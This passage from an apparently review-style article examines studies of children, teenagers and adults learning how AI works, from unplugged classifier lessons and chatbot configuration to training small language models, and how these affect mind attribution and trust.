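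DiPaola had also expected the programmers to feel less connected to Jibo, but they felt about as close to it as the other children did. All the children lived with the robot, and programming it added no closeness that DiPaola could detect. This makes it more likely that the teenagers in the Alexa workshop grew closer to Alexa because they talked to it for a week, not because they programmed it. DiPaola also suggests that the results may differ because the children had two months with Jibo instead of one week, or because they began by feeling about a point closer to it than the teenagers had felt to Alexa.

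Lessons about AI's social effects don't always coincide with lower trust. In the family workshop, Van Brummelen and colleagues found that children's trust that agents would be right rose slightly after the second day's talks and discussions (from 2.60 to 2.35, where lower means more often right, p = .021). Those sessions mentioned harms but asked the children to design technology that would help solve the world's problems, while DiPaola's classes returned each week to bias, privacy and manipulation. The questions also differed. DiPaola asked whether Jibo was trustworthy in general, and a child who worries about its camera could answer no and still believe what it says about the weather.

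## Children who learned classification without a computer

Most of the children and teenagers described so far learned about AI with talking machines, and the machines' appeal may have affected their answers as much as the lessons did. A lesson on paper avoids this problem. *Unplugged Activities on Machine Learning and Their Evaluation Through Mental States Attribution* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-hour session, held at a book fair and a science fair in Italy, in which children aged 9 to 12 used printed pictures to learn how classifiers work. The team collected more than 120 sets of questionnaires, of which 104 were complete both before and after the tasks.

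The session opened with a video in which a robot clears rubbish from the sea and never mistakes a fish for rubbish. The moderator suggested that the children teach a new robot to do the same. The children first answered 26 questions about the AI, then worked through ten short tasks.

In one task, the children had to apply a model that gives wrong answers. The model is a template for recognising smiles, with red areas and green spots marking where the eyes and mouth should be. A face counts as smiling only if its mouth lies completely inside the red area and touches the green spots, and its eyes fit their own areas in the same way. The template misclassifies some faces that are clearly smiling and some that clearly aren't. When a smiling face doesn't fit the template, the child has to answer that it is not smiling, because that is what the model would predict.

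Other tasks dealt with the examples that a model learns from. The children sorted cartoon fish into two groups after seeing a few labelled ones, and had to notice that only the combination of body colour and eye shape mattered. They judged whether a machine trained on a certain set of bird photographs would recognise a new picture showing only part of a bird. They also chose the three best pictures out of six for teaching a machine to recognise dogs. The children's choices did not train any program, and in most of these tasks the child did the machine's job by hand.

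### What changed after an hour

The questions came from the Attribution of Mental States scale, which Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, used to compare children's views of two humanoid robots. It has five groups of questions:

| Group | Examples of what the children are asked |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | Can it understand, learn, make a decision? |
| Emotive | Can it get angry, be happy, be scared? |
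| Intentions and desires | Can it make a wish, prefer one thing to another? |
| Imaginative | Can it tell a lie, make a joke, dream? |
| Perceptive | Can it see, hear, taste? |

At the fairs, the children could answer "a lot" (2 points), "a little" (1) or "not at all" (0), so total scores could range from 0 to 52.

Overall, the children attributed about as much to the AI after the tasks as before (p = .516). But their scores on the epistemic questions rose (p = .004), which meets the Bonferroni threshold of .01 for five groups of questions. The rise was small, at d = 0.29, where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Scores in the other four groups fell slightly, with p values ranging from .074 for imagination to .738 for emotions. (The test statistic printed for imagination, −1.080, does not match its p value. It is probably a misprint for −1.80,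 which does.)

Baldoni and colleagues predicted that the children would credit the AI with more agency (the ability to plan and decide) and less experience (the ability to feel). The results clearly supported only the first half of this prediction. Yet the researchers conclude that the children attributed fewer mental states in all four of the other groups, and that children "avoid humanizing" machine learning tools. The small drop in the imagination score may be real, but the emotion score hardly changed, and chance could easily explain the changes in desires and perception.

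Even the epistemic result is less secure than its p value suggests. When the researchers looked only at the 65 children who had stated their gender, they no longer found that answers to some groups of questions changed differently from others (p = .479). They reasonably attributed this to the smaller sample, but a more robust effect might still have produced a lower p value.

The children filled in the second questionnaire straight after the paper tasks, before they trained the on-screen robot. Training the robot therefore cannot have caused the rise in their epistemic score, although the researchers suggest that the score rose because the children had experienced how to train an AI system. The children trained the robot together, deciding as a group when it had seen enough fish and rubbish. This reportedly went well, and when the robot got something wrong, the children could say why, for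 example because a fish had the same colour as many of the pieces of rubbish. But they didn't fill in the questionnaire again afterwards, so the study didn't measure how training a model affected their beliefs.

The paper tasks may have caused the rise, but without a comparison group their effect is hard to separate from that of the way the moderator talked. The moderator introduced the tasks by telling the children they first had to find out how a robot learns. An hour later, the children answered a question about whether the AI could learn. Experimenters have produced shifts of this size just by hinting at the answer they want.

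Manzi and colleagues asked each child about a drawing of a human as well as a robot, and used the human as a baseline. Baldoni and colleagues report no such baseline. One would have helped a little, because if some children had simply become more willing to answer "a lot" the second time, their answers about a human would have risen too.

### The same scale in a robot course

The Turin team had already used the scale in a study with a comparison group, *Does Any AI-Based Activity Contribute to Develop AI Conception?* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2024). It covered twelve fifth and sixth grade classes at two Turin schools whose pupils came from very different social backgrounds. All the classes had three lessons of programming with visual blocks and then answered the questionnaire, this time about Codey Rocky, a small robot on rubber tracks. Six classes, chosen at random within each school,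 then had four more lessons, in which they made the robot exchange messages with a cartoon panda, avoid obstacles, follow a black line and obey spoken commands. The other six had only their normal schooling.

The extra lessons made no detectable difference. The average total fell from 20.77 to 19.78 among the 110 children who took them, and from 22.01 to 20.43 among the 82 who did not. Neither the falls nor the difference between the groups was significant. Random assignment makes this comparison stronger than most in this field, but uneven exclusions weaken it. The researchers dropped 44 children from the analysis, for reasons such as missed lessons, missing tests or lack of consent, which removed 29 per cent of the comparison group but only 9 per cent of the children on the full course.

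Baldoni and colleagues found the result surprising because the lessons were meant to show children that people program a robot's "intelligent" behaviour. The children had written such programs themselves and still attributed human mental states to the robot. The researchers explain this by saying that the course taught practical skills without giving the children much understanding of how the machine works.

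In the course, the children wrote rules for what the robot should do when its infrared sensor detected an obstacle, and a ready-made library turned their speech into text. The result counts against the idea that programming a robot lowers attribution, but it doesn't show how training a classifier would affect attribution, because the children did not train a model.

The flat result could also hide changes in individual answers, because the published figures are totals for the whole scale. A child who has programmed a robot to turn away from walls has a fairly good reason to say that it can make a decision, and perhaps a reason to stop saying that it can be scared. If many children changed their answers in this way, their totals would have stayed about the same.

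### Is it a mistake to say that a machine learns?

Some educators would count the rise in epistemic scores as a step backwards. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The effects of anthropomorphisation on students' mental models of AI* (2025), a guide for teachers, advises them to replace "the AI system learns" with wording that mentions people, such as "AI developers trained the system to…". The foundation gave similar advice in an earlier article, *How anthropomorphism hinders AI education*, but admitted that it is hard to follow because "machine learning" is itself a standard term in the field.

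This is sensible advice about emphasis, since it reminds children that somebody chose the examples. But "learn" also has a technical meaning, in which a program learns if examples make it better at a task. The fish-sorting robot learns in this sense, and it makes decisions in that it picks one label over another. A child can say both things without supposing that the robot has an inner life.

Children can also be mistaken in denying that machines learn. Mertala and Fagerlund (2023), in *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, analysed what 195 children wrote about AI in 2021. They classed 18 per cent of the children as having an anthropomorphic misconception, such as that robots can think or that AI is a life form. They classed 6 per cent as having the misconception that AI contains only knowledge that people have installed in advance. One of these children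 wrote that AI "is not learnt knowledge". On the Italian questionnaire, this child would presumably have answered "not at all" to the question about learning, and the false belief would have lowered the child's score.

"Understand" and "think" are harder to judge. Someone who says that a program understands fish may mean that it sorts them reliably, or that it knows what a fish is. A program that mistakes a fish for rubbish because of its colour doesn't know what a fish is in any ordinary sense. Baldoni and colleagues published only the average for the epistemic group, which combines these words with "learn" and "decide". If the rise came mostly from "learn", the children had picked up something true, but if it came from "understand", they may have come to overestimate the machine. Results for each question would largely settle this.

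They would not settle it completely, because two children can tick the same box and mean different things. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which people predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. On this view, people might talk about a robot's decisions because it is convenient, without believing that the robot has a mind. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts this, arguing that on a plausible understanding of the terms, it is not clear how people can attribute a mental state without committing themselves to the view that it is real.

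If Datteri is right, a child who uses "decide" in the human sense holds a belief about the robot's mind. But a child who means only that the program picks a label isn't attributing a mental state, so Datteri's argument doesn't apply. A researcher has to ask a follow-up question, as Druga and Ko did in their interviews, to find out which a child means.

### Separate verdicts for thinking and feeling

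The Raspberry Pi Foundation gives another reason for its advice. It warns that children who believe AI can think might also ascribe emotions to it, and then come to see it as having intentions and a moral character. The results from the Italian fairs are a small piece of evidence against this. Children there became more willing to say that AI can learn and decide, but their scores for emotions did not rise. However, the activity lasted only an hour, and a cartoon robot that sorts rubbish does little to suggest feelings. Children might respond differently to a chatbot that says it is happy to help.

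Other research suggests that people's attributions of emotional and cognitive capacities to machines can vary independently. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites a study in which people attributed more emotional capacities, but not more cognitive ones, to social robots than to robots with an economic role. Freire and colleagues argue that seeing a system as competent or as an agent does not imply that it has experiences or a welfare of its own, and they recommend judging each capacity on its own evidence. For example, a program that sorts fish clearly learns from examples, but hardly anyone would say it has feelings, though philosophers dispute whether any AI system could.

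The scale doesn't divide neatly into agency and experience. Baldoni and colleagues treat the epistemic questions as agency and the emotive, imaginative and perceptive ones as experience, but concede that intentions and desires fit neither. In *Development and validation of the Attribution of Mental States Questionnaire (AMS-Q)*, Miraglia, Peretti and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the scale on Italian adults and found three groups of answers instead of five. One group combined "learn", "understand" and "make a decision" with "love" and "be happy". Another combined "tell a lie" with "be sad" and "get angry", and the third contained the senses. These adults were rating human beings, who have all of these capacities, so the pattern may not hold for machines. Still, it is a reason to look at the individual questions before trusting any grouping of them.

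A single total is worse than any of these groupings. Suppose a child first says that the fish robot can't learn or decide at all (0 + 0), but can be happy and scared a lot (2 + 2), then reverses all four answers after a good lesson. The total for these questions is 4 both times, even though all four answers went from wrong to right. Another child might correctly believe at first that the robot can learn, then conclude from a lesson on programming that people put everything into it by hand. That child's total would fall by up to two points because a wrong belief replaced a correct one.

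In the 2024 paper, Baldoni and colleagues state that a lower score means the child has a better conception of the artificial mind. By that rule, the second child has improved and the first has learned nothing. In the 2026 paper, they say only that a lower score means the child attributes fewer mental states, which is all that can be concluded from the score. They then interpret both the rise in epistemic scores and the slight falls elsewhere as signs of better understanding. This may be right, but they did not publish scores for how well the children did the tasks, so there is no separate measure of understanding to check it against. Williams and colleagues did have such a measure for the younger children who trained PopBots, and the best performers were the most likely to see robots as more like people than toys.

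For some questions, a high rating is accurate. Adults in the study by Miraglia and colleagues rated a dog's senses higher than a human's (4.54 against 4.22 out of 5), presumably because dogs have a much better sense of smell. The accurate answer also depends on the machine. A program that sorts fish can't make a joke, but a chatbot can at least produce one, so a child who answers "a lot" for the chatbot and "not at all" for the fish sorter has judged both well.

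## Young people who built chatbots and small language models

A chatbot replies in whole sentences, often as "I", which gives people many more reasons to treat it as a person than a program that only labels fish. Young people can now make their own chatbots by writing instructions for a language model that has already been trained. They can also train a small language model on text they have chosen, which produces much worse sentences but lets them see more of the process.

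### Writing instructions for a chatbot

Ozturk and colleagues ran workshops in which 115 learners made 119 chatbots. The 76 youngest were second and third graders at a summer school. Another 24, aged 10 to 13, came to a two-day camp, and 15 high school students took five online sessions. Besides the confidence slider, the software had sliders for transparency (how openly the chatbot explains its limits), formality, and assertiveness (whether it backs down when a user disagrees). The older two groups could also upload documents for the chatbot to draw on, switch between six language models, and have a second model check a reply for errors.

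Students wrote settings for their chatbots, talked to them and changed what they disliked. They then tried one another's chatbots, noted any false answers on a form, and revised again. They edited the rules more than any other setting.

The system produced some of the false answers deliberately. For each request, a separate model graded the student's settings for clarity, specific limits and consistency. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it still read well but was factually wrong. Nothing on the screen revealed this, and students could stop it only by improving their settings until no grade was low.

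The researchers staged plausible mistakes so that students could learn to spot false answers. But because the mistakes depended on the grade given to students' instructions, students also learned that vague instructions cause false answers and careful ones prevent them. Clear instructions may help with an ordinary chatbot, but they don't reliably stop it from making things up. One middle schooler said that the chatbot had been "hallucinating" (making things up) until they added a rule to double-check information, which "helped a lot". The rule may have helped mainly by raising the grade, which switched off the staged errors.

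Only the middle and high school students filled in questionnaires before and after the workshops. The middle school students' ratings of their own understanding of AI rose from 0.75 to 1.39 (d = 1.07), on a scale that apparently ran from −2 to 2. Their awareness of false answers rose from 0.81 to 1.35 (d = 1.27), and their confidence that they could build a trustworthy chatbot rose most, from 0.10 to 1.06 (d = 1.90). The high school students' gains were similar.

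These changes are large, but students were rating themselves on statements such as "I understand how chatbots work" after a course on the subject. The questionnaire also included factual questions, such as how a language model picks its next word. Ozturk and colleagues report only the self-ratings, so the students may have gained more confidence than knowledge.

The study measured anthropomorphism with a single statement: "I sometimes treat AI chatbots as if they have human feelings or thoughts." Agreement rose in both groups, but not significantly (p = .111 in middle school and .125 in high school). A before-and-after comparison of 24 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 0.6 standard deviations. With 15 people, the change has to be nearly 0.8 standard deviations for the same chance. The study is therefore too small to distinguish a modest rise from no change. It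 found no fall in agreement, even though the high school course included a session on how AI has no real feelings or opinions when it sounds as if it does.

The statement is also about behaviour, so a student who has spent an hour arguing with a chatbot that wouldn't change its answer might agree with the statement more afterwards without believing that the chatbot has feelings. The questionnaire had no general rating of trust in AI and no question about catastrophic risk, and nobody tested whether students would act on a false answer.

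### Why a chatbot that lies can seem trustworthy

Middle schoolers designed ten of their 34 hobby chatbots to fail. Five gave false answers, and five gave nonsensical or off-topic ones. One student who had made a "false GPT" and a "science GPT" called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

The student's trust in the false GPT makes sense because the student knew what it was for and judged it by whether it did that. A classmate who hadn't been told its purpose would have had good reason not to rely on it. When students say they trust something they have built, they may mean only that it works, so their statements are weak evidence of whether they would believe an ordinary chatbot.

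Many of the chatbots did rather poorly at what the students had designed them to do. Ozturk and colleagues had a language model rate 1,568 exchanges with 61 chatbots built by middle and high school students, and only 45 per cent of the exchanges fitted the chatbot's stated purpose. The middle schoolers' hobby chatbots followed their designs least well.

Another middle schooler turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" for a chatbot that was supposed to be wrong, but set confidence to medium for a study helper so that users could correct it. This student clearly understood that sounding sure is different from being right, though others may not have. On a scale from 1 to 3, middle school students set confidence at 2.62 on average and high school students at 2.29. High school students also set transparency higher, and in interviews they more often said that a trustworthy chatbot should admit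 its limits. But the groups differed in schedule, setting and lessons as well as age, so the researchers treat these contrasts as ideas to test.

### Talking toys

The youngest children used a version of the software called ToyTalk. They photographed a favourite toy, answered questions such as what its special job was, and then typed or spoke to a chatbot that played the toy. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) analysed the children's settings and conversations.

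The 76 children studied by Xiao and colleagues are almost certainly the 76 youngest in the study by Ozturk and colleagues. Both papers describe 45 second graders and 33 third graders from five schools in the southeastern United States, with three teachers and the same software, and they share four authors. Xiao and colleagues explain that the 78 children became 76 because one family declined to take part in the research and one child attended only the first week. The two papers therefore cover about 115 young people, and ToyTalk isn't independent confirmation of the other results.

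When the children described their toy's personality, two thirds used words such as "kind" or "friendly", and few mentioned intelligence or knowledge. The most common rules were about manners, such as not saying bad words or bullying anyone. One child in the study by Ozturk and colleagues judged a chatbot by its character's conduct rather than the accuracy of its answers. An elementary teacher reported that the child couldn't trust the chatbot, which was based on a story the class had shared, because the character ate other people's food.

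Xiao and colleagues counted 1,541 of the children's 2,539 messages as tests of the toy in some way. The children asked its name, its job and which dinosaur was the largest, told it to fly, and later checked whether it remembered what they had said. About a third of the 68 children with usable conversations asked about their relationship with the toy, with questions such as "Do you like me?" and "Do you trust me?" Nineteen children made a false statement to see whether the toy would accept it.

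Children can also test a chatbot this way without building one. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) gave 63 pupils three to ten minutes with a finished chatbot that talked about dinosaurs, shoes or astronomy. Some of them asked questions to which they already knew the answers. A seventh grader who asked how big a T. rex was, and got the right answer, concluded that the chatbot was a reliable source. Testing a chatbot with easy questions can lead children to trust it more than they should.

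Xiao and colleagues also found 58 episodes in which the toy's replies didn't match what a child expected, most often because the toy got its own name or history wrong. In 48 of them, the child corrected it, reminded it or explained again ("Your name is Will"). One child insisted "listen yes you can", and another accused the toy of lying. A child changed the settings and tested the toy again in only three episodes. One of these children had made the toy a fisherman. When it denied being one, the child rewrote its purpose and asked, "What about now?"

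The conversations show how the children treated the toys but not what they thought the toys were, because Xiao and colleagues didn't ask the children about their beliefs. The children may have told a chatbot its name because they saw it as a person to persuade rather than a program to fix. But telling a chatbot its name often works, because the software passes recent messages back to the model with each new one, and it is quicker than opening a settings page. Children have also long told toys what their names are without thinking the toys were alive.

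### How counting words produces sentences

The children who made talking toys never saw where the replies came from. *LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026) describes workshops that use paper, pencil and dice to show where a language model's words come from. Participants count which word follows which in a children's book, and the finished table of counts is their language model.

Suppose the entire training text is three lines from a recipe: "add milk and stir", "add salt and stir" and "add milk and wait". Counting gives this table:

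| Word | What comes next, and how often |
|---|---|
| add | milk (2), salt (1) |
| milk | and (2) |
| salt | and (1) |
| and | stir (2), wait (1) |

To write a line, start with "add" and roll a die. Milk followed "add" in two cases out of three, so 1 to 4 means "milk" and 5 or 6 means "salt". The next word is always "and". A second roll then chooses "stir" or "wait" with the same odds. The chance of getting "add salt and wait" is

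1/3 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/9

This line appears nowhere in the training text, but it is easy to see where every piece of it came from.

Students can change how likely one word is to follow another by changing the text. If a student adds two lines that both read "add salt and taste", "salt" follows "add" three times out of five, so its probability rises from 33 to 60 per cent. Swift's paper version of fine-tuning works much like this. Participants count the word pairs in a new text on a smaller grid and add these counts to the old ones.

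A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely words. In the original table, milk is twice as likely as salt. At temperature T, it is 2^(1/T) times as likely, so the program picks milk about 85 per cent of the time at 0.4 and about 61 per cent at 1.6. Raising the temperature makes the text less predictable and repetitive, but many of the surprises are nonsense.

Swift has run these workshops with about 400 people, from school pupils to senior Australian public servants, but hasn't tested them before and after. Participants most often conclude that language models are "just" doing probability at scale, without reasoning or understanding. The exercise can't establish this. A table based only on the previous word couldn't solve an unfamiliar algebra problem, while a large language model, which processes thousands of words at once, often can. Whether that counts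 as reasoning is disputed. Participants who take the comparison too literally could leave with a better idea of how text generation works but a worse idea of what large models can do.

### Teenagers who train on text they chose

BabyGPTs are tiny language models that teenagers design with nanoGPT, a small, free program for training the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Unlike models that keep a table of counts, they learn by adjusting weights, and they use a longer stretch of preceding text. *Building babyGPTs* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai, 2025) describes a five-day workshop for 35 ninth graders at an American public school and follows one group of three in detail.

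This group wanted a model that would write Marvel film scripts. They chose their favourite films, found the scripts online and pasted them into a file. They then ran a small program that split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first Iron Man script gave them 30,000 tokens and the second only 15,000, so they kept adding films until they had 80,050. They also argued about whether they were allowed to use the scripts.

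The students then chose how long the model should train. A researcher trained it overnight because the school's security settings blocked students from training it on their laptops. One version trained for five minutes (200 rounds of adjustment) and another for an hour (2,400 rounds). The next day, the students gave the models openings such as "Make Captain America evil" and read the results aloud. A few lines could have come from a film. Others contained invented words such as "radioise", and the students couldn't tell which character was speaking. One student said it sounded like "someone drunk trying to write this".

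The workshop ended before this group could fix their data and train again. *Building to Understand* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer workshop at a science centre, where 16 teenagers aged 14 and 15 completed that last step. They made seven models, including one for pop lyrics and one for graduation speeches. A model for recipes from children's television wrote "teaspoon salt" three times in a row and later went off topic with "I love when Peppermint Patty". After looking at the first results, the teenagers rewrote their data. Two boys who were combining the cartoon *Bluey* with horror films removed one film, the swearing and stray web links, and added 20 cartoon episodes. The graduation speech team took out relatives' names.

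This gives students the same cycle of testing, adding examples and retraining as in classifier training, but the output is sentences. Younger children can do something similar with simpler tools, such as the one for ages 8 to 16 in *Little Language Models* (Dhariwal and Dhariwal, 2025). Lane's *Exploring Language Models in Scratch with Machine Learning for Kids* has children build a toy language model before they use a bigger one.

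Morales-Navarro and colleagues searched 26 hours of recordings from the science centre for ideas the teenagers expressed as they worked. Several explained that the model adjusts weights or predicts the next token. But some also said that it searches its training text for an answer, or gives the average answer, and the same person could hold both views. One teenager spoke of "some probability of word tokens" and elsewhere said that models "search data". Another said of the AI, "it starts with searching, then it thinks of it". Several days of work on a model had evidently not replaced their old ideas with a single correct one.

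The teenagers also disagreed about who is to blame when a model does harm. One of the graduation speech designers said "we're responsible because we gave it the information it needs", which resembles the shift of agency towards people that Druga and Ko described. But a girl on the television recipe team blamed the user, "because the system provides what the consumer asks". One boy held the system responsible for wrong facts, and its makers responsible if the output was meant to harm someone. So the teenagers didn't always trace a model's behaviour back to its makers, even though they had chosen the data themselves.

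Neither babyGPT study measured mind attribution, trust or belief in catastrophic risk. Nor did either compare the teenagers' ideas before and after building the models, so the teenagers may already have had even the technical understanding they showed. The science centre group had attended four earlier workshops, and most of them had taken computing courses. They discussed copyright, jobs, false information, discrimination and the electricity that models use, but the researchers' list of 20 ideas doesn't include losing control of AI.

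### Training and fine-tuning as homework

Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, collected students' answers before and after they trained a language model. They built a tool that trains a small model in a web browser and set it as homework in a first-year computing course at a Finnish university. Students picked a collection of text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and could start with an untrained model or fine-tune one that already wrote passable text. An untrained model produces random characters at first and usually produces something coherent within minutes.

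Before and after the homework, 162 students explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13 to 38 per cent (p < .001). Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated from English, fell from 37 to 10. The significance test wrongly assumes that the two sets of answers came from different people, as Druga and Ko's also did, but the shift is too large for this to matter much.

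It is less clear how far the new explanations apply beyond the homework. Students often wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short, which is right for a model trained for a few minutes on a laptop. But commercial chatbots train on enormous amounts of text and still make things up, so some students may have applied a lesson about the small model to systems where it explains less. The tool also shows whether there is enough data for the chosen model, so students could easily pick up this answer from the screen.

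Pope and Tedre also report that students moved away from anthropomorphic explanations, but they give no separate figures for this. Their most relevant published category is students who blamed errors on the model's lack of human intelligence. Those students were denying that the model has a human-like mind, so a fall in such answers wouldn't show that anthropomorphism had fallen. The study did not measure trust or views about risk. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show that training a model teaches more than writing prompts for one, although the researchers present the result as a reason to go beyond prompting.

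### Would training reduce social treatment more than configuring?

Configuring a chatbot and training a model could plausibly affect people differently. A child who configures a chatbot describes its personality and job, then gets replies in that character's voice without seeing the text behind them. A teenager who trains a model spends days working with the text. When the model repeats "teaspoon salt" three times, the teenager can easily tell where the words came from, and there is no character to interact with. Configuring might therefore encourage people to treat AI socially, while training might make them think about its sources. None of these studies tests this hypothesis.

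The children who configured toys talked to them as characters, while the teenagers who trained models mostly talked about data. But the children were 7 to 9 years old and had brought a toy they already knew, whereas the teenagers were 14 or 15 and had lessons on artificial neurons. The toys could also hold a conversation, which a model that writes "radioise" cannot. The teenagers may have treated their models as machines simply because the models wrote so badly. If so, the effect of training a babyGPT could disappear once the teenagers used ChatGPT.

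Fine-tuning might even have the opposite effect. If someone took a model that already writes well and trained it further on their grandmother's letters, it would produce fluent text in her style. They would know where the words came from, but might still feel that someone familiar was speaking.

A fair test would randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same fluent model, teaching and time. One group would write instructions for a character, and the other would fine-tune the model on text in that character's voice. Both groups would then rate their own chatbot and an ordinary commercial one, with separate questions about thinking and feeling. They would also decide whether to accept some answers that the researchers know to be false.

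## Adults and children who were told how AI works but built nothing

Several experiments, most of them randomised, have tested what explanations of AI do on their own, without any building.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the full results of their video experiment with 470 American adults and add a follow-up with 604 more. None of the 470 had studied or worked in computing, and all rated their knowledge of AI as basic at best.

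The three videos shared a narrator, an introduction and a passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text. In the machine video, the narrator then explained how a model uses clues such as "favorite" and "summer" to predict the next word in "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". The tool video covered what models are useful for and how to word a request. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend and called models "social and intelligent beings". A fourth group watched no video.

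Only the companion video changed how much of a mind people saw in language models. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions and feeling happy | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

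The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned. They grouped the capacities by which ones people rated alike, so the groupings differ from those in the 2025 version of their paper.

Based on the published averages, people who watched the machine or tool video gave an overall rating of about 2.38, compared with 2.44 for those who watched nothing. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be as large as about a quarter of a point. Emotional ratings were already too low to fall much, but cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. Perhaps viewers saw no conflict between predicting words and being able to reason or remember. The narrator of the machine video also spoke of "context understanding" and never said that models lack thoughts or feelings, so viewers would have had to draw that conclusion themselves.

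Agreement with "I trust the results from LLMs" was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), with the other two groups in between. The people who saw the most mind in language models therefore trusted their output least. Compared with people who saw no video, those who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70), so that video didn't make people warier in general either.

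### Answers that contradict themselves

In the August 2025 follow-up, new participants watched either the same videos or none and answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers so that half were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. For example, one answer began with the claim that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but later included the claim that diving there "has been completely banned".

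Chen and colleagues measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. All four groups matched it 74 to 77 per cent of the time, so the videos made no detectable difference overall. When Theta's answers were consistent, people who had watched the machine video agreed with it 87 per cent of the time, about as often as everyone else. But they agreed with it only 57 per cent of the time when it contradicted itself, compared with about 64 per cent in the other groups. Their drop from consistent to inconsistent answers was larger than in the group without a video (p = .004). Each person saw four inconsistent answers, so the video led to roughly one fewer being accepted for every four viewers.

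This vigilance is useful but narrow. It does not help people catch wrong answers that are internally consistent, and participants generally agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Half of the self-contradictory answers also reached the right conclusion, so rejecting more of them would not in itself have made participants more accurate.

Working with Theta may have changed beliefs in a way that the machine video did not. Half of the participants rated the models' mental capacities after the questions instead of before. Among those who had watched the tool video, cognitive ratings were lower after working with Theta (4.79 against 5.33, p = .015), and the companion group showed a similar difference (5.41 against 5.83, p = .042). The difference was not significant across all the video groups combined, and neither group's result would remain significant after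 a Bonferroni correction for four groups. Still, children who train classifiers also see a machine make many mistakes. If their opinion of it falls, the cause may be those mistakes, which people can also see when they use a finished product.

### Telling children what a robot cannot do

van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, went further than explaining a mechanism. At Dutch primary schools, 144 children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. For half of the children, chosen at random, she explained that people had put the story into Nao's computer, that robots can't think on their own, and that Nao "doesn't feel anything". She also turned the robot round to show that it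 would carry on talking without noticing. The other children heard equally long remarks about things like fairy tales and football.

Afterwards, the children rated statements from 1 to 5. On four statements about Nao's mind, such as "Nao can think for itself", children who had heard the unrelated remarks averaged 3.53 and those who had heard about Nao's limits averaged 1.60, a very large difference of about three standard deviations. Trust averaged 4.33 among the children who had heard the unrelated remarks and 3.89 among those who had heard about Nao's limits, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Both groups felt about equally close to Nao.

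The first result partly measures whether the children remembered and accepted what the experimenter had just told them, because the statements closely matched those remarks. Less specific questions produced smaller differences. On a nine-point scale from human to machine, the average moved from 5.03 to 6.00, still near the middle. The feeling of being with a real person fell only from 3.78 to 3.46. Evidently, the children could learn that Nao had no thoughts or feelings and still feel to some extent that they were with a real person.

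In three earlier studies that van Straten and colleagues discuss, information about a robot's mechanical nature had little or no effect. Children in one of them watched somebody program a robot and still said it had feelings and free will. The researchers suggest that children can believe both that people build and control a robot and that it has a mind, so learning how it is made need not change their belief that it has a mind. This would also explain why the machine video had no effect on adults' ratings, and why the children in Bernstein's museum study could call robots alive while knowing they came from a factory. The earlier studies also used group discussions, open questions or yes-or-no answers, which may have missed smaller changes.

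Some information about how a robot works does contradict the idea that it has a mind of its own. In *The wizard and I* (2022), an experiment with 168 children aged 7 to 10, some children could see that a person was controlling the Nao robot remotely. They thought it less autonomous and less human-like than the other children did, but trusted it just as much and felt just as close to it. Learning that a language model predicts words contradicts the idea less directly, because no person is choosing its replies.

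In *Transparent robots* (2023), an experiment with 276 children, the robot told some of them about its limits. Those children trusted it less and felt less close to it than the others did, and the analysis linked the lower trust to lower anthropomorphism. This seems to conflict with the result for adults, who trusted language models least after the companion video, but the difference may come from how trust was measured. Chen and colleagues asked adults whether they trusted a model's results, while in the 2020 study trust meant believing that Nao was honest and could keep a secret. A child who learns that Nao has no mind has a reason to lower this rating whatever the quality of its answers, because something without a mind can't be honest in the ordinary sense.

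Lessons about what robots can't do may also become outdated. To show that Nao couldn't really converse, the experimenter in the 2020 study had children answer "pizza" when the robot was prepared only for "fries" or "pancakes". A robot running a current language model could easily handle that answer. A child who had learned to recognise a machine by its failure to respond might conclude that the newer robot really does think.

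### Ten answers instead of one

A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, which hides the role of chance in how it picks words. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, both a single answer and sets of ten answers to the same question from GPT-4, now an old model. Seeing ten answers had no significant effect on trust or anthropomorphism. But the study was too small to detect anything less than a fairly large effect, and the participants anthropomorphised little to begin with.

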